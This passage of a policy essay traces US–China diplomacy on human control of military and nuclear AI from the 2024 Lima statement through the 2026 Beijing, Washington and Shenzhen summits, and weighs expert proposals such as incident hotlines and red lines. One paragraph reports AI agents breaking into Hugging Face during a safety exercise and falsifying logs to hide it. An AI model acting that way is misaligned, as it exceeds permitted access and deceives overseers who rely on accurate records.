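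Evangelista is cautious about applying the Soviet experience to China. Soviet scientists had privileged access to their leaders, and he asks whether Chinese scientists have the same access and whether China's leaders could follow their advice if the security establishment objected. He also points out that the scientists' meetings were special because unofficial contact between Americans and Soviets was rare. Americans and Chinese have many more ways to hear from each other, so any one group of experts is less likely to have told its government something the government could not have learned elsewhere.

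## What the two governments did after November 2024

In Lima, Sullivan declined to predict what might follow the statement on nuclear weapons. The two governments announced nothing further on the subject for the next eighteen months. They did not agree to resume talks on AI until Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and most of what officials have said about the new talks is not about nuclear weapons. These later events bear on how much the Lima statement was worth, and so on how much credit anyone deserves for it, but they don't show who produced it.

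### From Lima to the end of 2025

Biden left office nine weeks after the summit. Sullivan had spoken in August 2024 of work towards another round of AI talks, but the administration never held one. The newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that the two governments did not formally discuss the risks of AI between the Geneva meeting and Trump's visit. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that little cooperation had followed the promise about nuclear weapons.

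The two governments left the Lima sentence unchanged. Neither publicly defined "human control", offered a way to check the other's conduct, or named officials to work on the subject together. In May 2026 Remler and Stokes were still recommending moving the discussion to the working level, and in September a Chinese member of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue was still asking for a shared definition. These requests suggest that officials had not done this work privately in 2025.

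Congress addressed the subject, but only for American forces. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2025, which Biden signed five weeks after Lima, makes it American policy that AI should not weaken nuclear safeguards. These include confirming that an order is genuine and requiring people to act before a president's decision is carried out. The act therefore covers steps after the decision, which Biden and Xi had left out. But the provision is a statement of policy, and the bill had been moving through Congress since the spring. It continues the American policy of 2022 more than it carries out the Lima statement.

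In late 2025 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a resolution on the possible risks of AI in the command, control and communication systems of nuclear weapons. Neither the United States nor China voted for it. The resolution dealt with whole systems, so a government could oppose it and still keep the narrower promise the two countries made in Lima. Even so, both passed up an obvious chance to publicly support something similar to that promise.

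### Another promise to talk

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, two years after the Geneva meeting. China's foreign ministry announced afterwards that he and Xi had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Xi and Biden had made a similar agreement at Woodside. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* noted that the White House had not formally announced the dialogue, although Trump and his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had more or less confirmed it in interviews.

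Bessent wanted the talks to keep powerful AI models away from "non-state actors", such as criminals and terrorists. TAG24 links this concern to Mythos, a model that the American company Anthropic had withheld from public release to keep hackers from exploiting it. The Chinese announcement did not include the dialogue's topics. Sun Chenghao of CISS expected broader topics than in 2024, possibly including AI's effect on youth employment. He thought that discussing chip exports in separate meetings might improve the atmosphere.

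Bessent said the talks could start within four to eight weeks, but they took about eighteen to start. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* relayed a Reuters report that Bessent would lead the American side in the first dialogue on AI under Trump. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told Reuters that the two sides were unlikely to solve major problems but might try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model.

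The talks took place in New York in September, a few days before Xi's state visit. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, reports that Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's offices, and that American officials proposed a way for each country to notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. A spokesman for China's commerce ministry called this the first dialogue on AI "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). This was the eighth round of talks under the mechanism, which also covered tariffs and investment.

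Responsibility for the AI talks had therefore passed from the technology officials and diplomats who handled them under Biden to the treasury secretary, who discussed AI with the vice premier he also met about trade. This arrangement was adequate for discussing incidents at AI companies but less suited to discussing control of nuclear launches.

The arms control department of China's foreign ministry is formally responsible for AI and also handles nuclear weapons, according to *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Washington has no single equivalent and divides the subject among the National Security Council, the State Department, the Pentagon and others. If the two governments had wanted to build on the Lima statement, the Chinese department could have taken on the work, but the new dialogue began elsewhere.

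### The Washington summit

Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September 2026, and each side published the results two days later. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), which Lonergan quotes, announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", with the next exchange in the dialogue due by November. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported the same dialogue, channel and month, but called the technology AI.

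The Trump administration prefers to call AI "super intelligence". The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and continued to write "artificial intelligence". The disagreement was harmless, but it shows why one government's account of what both leaders accepted needs confirmation from the other.

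In *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Xi says that the two countries can continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI, and that "AI must be kept under human control". The American wording on AI that Lonergan quotes contains no similar statement about human control. Lonergan thinks Xi's sentence echoes the Lima statement.

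Xi could have said the 2026 sentence even if the Lima meeting had never happened, because China's *Global AI Governance Initiative* of 2023 had already asked for the same thing. The foreign ministry presents the sentence as Xi's own remark, not as something the two presidents agreed, and it concerns AI in general. It is good evidence that Beijing still supports the principle, but poor evidence that anyone was working on the nuclear promise.

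Lonergan describes the dialogue and the incident channel as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary, usually non-binding steps that make a rival's conduct easier to understand and lower the risk of accidental conflict. Neither measure includes enforcement or verification, and she does not think either would restrain AI development or change the balance of power. Even so, a working channel would go further than the Lima statement because it would require officials to act when an incident occurred.

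The two governments first have to decide what counts as an AI incident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Triolo says that each government would need its own system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other. He gives the example of an autonomous AI agent breaking into websites in either country. This kind of break-in had recently happened when nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models penetrated the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that both countries' leaders should quickly learn of any incident that affected nuclear command systems.

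By 17 November, nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*.

### Whether the November exchange took place

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. Bessent had said on 10 November that the meeting would advance the new dialogue. He said both sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping the technology subject to human judgment, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026).

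The presidents talked about AI, but neither government appears to have announced a separate session of officials by 28 November, with an agenda and a list of participants like those published for Geneva. The governments may count the presidents' conversation as the promised exchange, since Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio sat beside Trump at the start of the leaders' meeting, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

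The next day, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He then said, more narrowly, that no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports both versions). He did not mention nuclear weapons. A nuclear strike would be a major military operation, so the understanding would include the Lima promise and extend it to conventional war, where AI already has many more uses.

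The reported agreement on human control of military SI would be a large step, if China agreed to it. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives the Chinese account, in which Xi said that the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". This is almost exactly the wording of the 2023 initiative, and it does not mention military operations. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) also reports that the two sides will draw up an action plan for a "relationship of strategic stability". The plan could cover AI and nuclear weapons, but Xinhua uses the phrase for the whole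 relationship, including trade.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Both presidents affirm human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Talks to keep powerful models from non-state actors (Bessent) | An intergovernmental dialogue on AI, with no stated scope |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue and an incident channel | A dialogue and an incident channel; Xi says AI must stay under human control |
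| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Both presidents agree that humans must be involved in major military action (Bessent) | Xi says AI must always remain under human control |

Vaddi's test for an arms control success with China was whether the same sentence appears in both governments' accounts of a meeting. The Lima statement meets that test, as do the dialogue and the channel agreed in Washington, but the Shenzhen understanding does not. Bessent may have accurately described something Xi said in the room, but Xi's officials have not committed to it in writing. More than a week after the summit, Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

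This makes the Lima statement look somewhat better. Sullivan's negotiators produced little more than a sentence in a year's work, but they made sure Beijing would publish it too.

### What the experts asked for next

The unofficial talks continued, and the Chinese participants became more willing to discuss nuclear weapons in public. Xiao and Zhu had left the subject out of their April 2024 history of the dialogue. By May 2026 Sun was proposing that the two governments deepen the Lima consensus with detailed methods for assessing and controlling risk. He thought a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and control was unrealistic, so he wanted the governments to agree on what AI must never do there. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University also listed "red lines" in nuclear command among suitable subjects for official talks, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously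 optimistic*.

The most likely reason for the change is that Xi had already endorsed human control of nuclear decisions, so a scholar in Beijing could recommend building on it without getting ahead of the government. The collection of essays that CISS published in June 2026 also follows official policy. Xiao and colleagues introduce it with the agreement that Trump and Xi had reached the month before. Since Lima, the presidents have had a good deal of influence on the experts, whether or not the experts influenced them before it.

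Sisson and Jiang Tianjiao, who both took part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, made the most specific proposals in September, shortly before the Washington summit. The proposals appeared in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, which gives an American and a Chinese perspective. According to The Straits Times, Sisson argued that only humans should have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the country under attack might be unable to tell whether the attack was ordered or accidental.

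Sisson's proposal avoids the question of a complete ban on such intrusions, which had divided the Chinese and American experts in the Carnegie Endowment's 2021 study. Her rule would still let both countries use cyber operations in a war, provided that a person chose to do so. That should make it easier for Americans to accept, but the Chinese may find it less valuable because it would still permit a deliberate American attack.

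Jiang wanted explicit red lines against AI deciding to use nuclear weapons or attacking nuclear command systems on its own, and protection for infrastructure such as energy, finance and healthcare. He also asked for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", because two countries could otherwise use the same words to justify different amounts of machine autonomy. For example, both countries could say that a human controls the decision, in line with the Lima statement, even if one requires an officer to examine the evidence for an attack before the president decides and the other lets the president approve a machine's recommendation in thirty seconds.

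His last proposal was a military hotline for AI incidents. If one country's defensive system responded automatically to suspicious activity and the other took the response for an attack, officials could use the line to explain that the action was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. Carla Freeman, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, questions how useful even the existing military hotline is. Chinese officials refused American calls after a suspected spy balloon crossed the United States in February 2023. She thinks nobody in the Chinese system wants to speak to the Americans until the leaders have settled on a response. That may take days, but an exchange of automated cyberattacks could be over in minutes.

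The Straits Times reported before the summit that neither government had publicly endorsed these proposals. The closest they have come to adopting one since then is the incident channel. Xiao had recommended a communication mechanism for AI incidents in May, Jiang recommended his hotline in September, and the presidents agreed to a channel about two weeks later. This sequence alone doesn't show that the experts' recommendations led to the agreement.

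The experts' advice may have helped, but the same difficulties arise as with Lima. The break-in at Hugging Face had given both governments an obvious reason to want warnings. Jiang's hotline would connect the two militaries, whereas the American proposal came up in talks led by the Treasury. Officials met He Lifeng only days after the article appeared, and they had very likely prepared their own proposal by then. Xiao's suggestion came early enough to matter, but there is no public evidence that anyone in Washington acted on it. The governments have not taken up the definition or the red lines, which are the parts of the experts' advice that are hardest to get elsewhere.

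### Why so little followed

The change of administration is the simplest explanation for the long silence. The Americans who negotiated the Lima sentence lost their jobs two months later, and Trump's officials had no particular reason to finish Biden's work. Bessent presented human involvement in military decisions as an achievement of Trump's trip to Asia.

But Biden's officials had not managed a second round of AI talks either, in the six months between Geneva and the election or in the weeks after it. The explanation also does not cover the period since May 2026, in which Trump and Xi have met three times and discussed AI each time without defining human control or setting up any known process for nuclear command. Xi and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, stayed in office throughout, so China's leaders, at least, had not forgotten what they agreed to in Lima.

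If the change of administration was still the main cause, any influence the experts had may have been real but short-lived, because it would have depended on particular officials trusting particular former colleagues. Kahl had served in Biden's Pentagon, and many of the people he could easily have called left government in January 2025. The dialogue would then have had to start again with officials who had no ties to it. That would be a reason to continue unofficial talks through a change of government, as Brookings and CISS did, but it would also mean that their earlier work had little lasting effect in Washington.

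There is plenty of evidence of distrust. Before the May summit, the White House accused Chinese entities of stealing American technology on an "industrial scale", and Beijing blocked Meta from buying an AI start-up founded in China. A Chinese commentator named Chen, quoted by Asia Times, predicted that Washington would not compromise on export controls and said it only wanted "maximum political gain at minimum cost" before its midterm elections. He expected Washington's containment of China to become more obvious after the elections.

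On 16 November, soon after those elections, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced American chips in other countries. The rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Chen could reasonably feel vindicated, although the timing had domestic causes too. Trump's cabinet members were quarrelling over chip exports, and the head of Nvidia had just lost his job over a relationship with a suspected Chinese agent. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Bessent's department, the Treasury, wrote the rule with the National Security Council. Bessent, the lead American official in the AI dialogue, was therefore also responsible for the measure China most resented.

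Chris McGuire, who had brought the idea of human control into Biden's White House, thinks that results like those of the September summit may already be close to the most that US–China relations allow. He told a panel at the Council on Foreign Relations that the United States is ahead in AI, but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

Distrust cannot be the whole explanation, because it was just as strong in 2024, when Xi accepted the Lima sentence, and it did not prevent an agreement on the incident channel in 2026. It matters most when an agreement requires a government to reveal something. A country can promise human control without revealing anything, but to prove that it is keeping the promise, it would have to describe its warning systems, its software and the steps between an alert and a launch, which it would especially want to keep from its rival.

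The two governments took no further step on nuclear command. This counts against the view that the unofficial talks built trust, because lasting trust should have made a further step easier. It counts less against the view that the experts supplied information. If they told Washington that Beijing would accept a sentence about human control, that information was no longer useful once Xi had accepted the sentence in public. To contribute again, the experts would have had to learn something new.

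The third explanation is that the Lima statement gave officials nothing to implement. It sets no deadline or task and uses no term that either government would have to interpret. American policy already required more than the statement did, and China's leaders already kept the decision to use nuclear weapons to themselves, so each government could consider its promise already kept, and some of what looks like neglect may be compliance.

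The Shenzhen understanding supports this explanation, because a different American president and Xi discussed a broader principle, again without public definitions or procedures. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a research institute in Washington, told VOA that unless governments define which decisions must remain with humans, commanders under pressure may come to rely on machines' recommendations. He added that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. The Brookings–Tsinghua teams had been writing such scenarios for years, but mostly in private.

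Of the three explanations, the generality of the promise best accounts for the lack of progress on nuclear weapons, and the change of administration best accounts for the months of inactivity in 2025. Neither is entirely separate from the third, distrust, since the negotiators probably settled for a general sentence because a detailed one would have failed. Even governments that wanted to go further would also need to decide who could speak for them, a practical obstacle that has little to do with any of the three. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* counts at least eight Chinese ministries, agencies and other bodies with an interest in AI safety talks, none with clear authority to judge the risks of advanced models, and finds that American evaluation is voluntary and incomplete. It expects the process to take at least one or two years.

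If the promise was too general to implement, the experts' influence on it, however large, had little practical effect. At most, they helped two presidents publicly state something neither intended to violate. That has some value, because Sun, Jiang and Sisson can now ask the governments to build on a principle both have accepted. But a government trying to carry out the Lima promise would need the experts' more detailed work on definitions and accidents, which neither government has publicly taken up so far.
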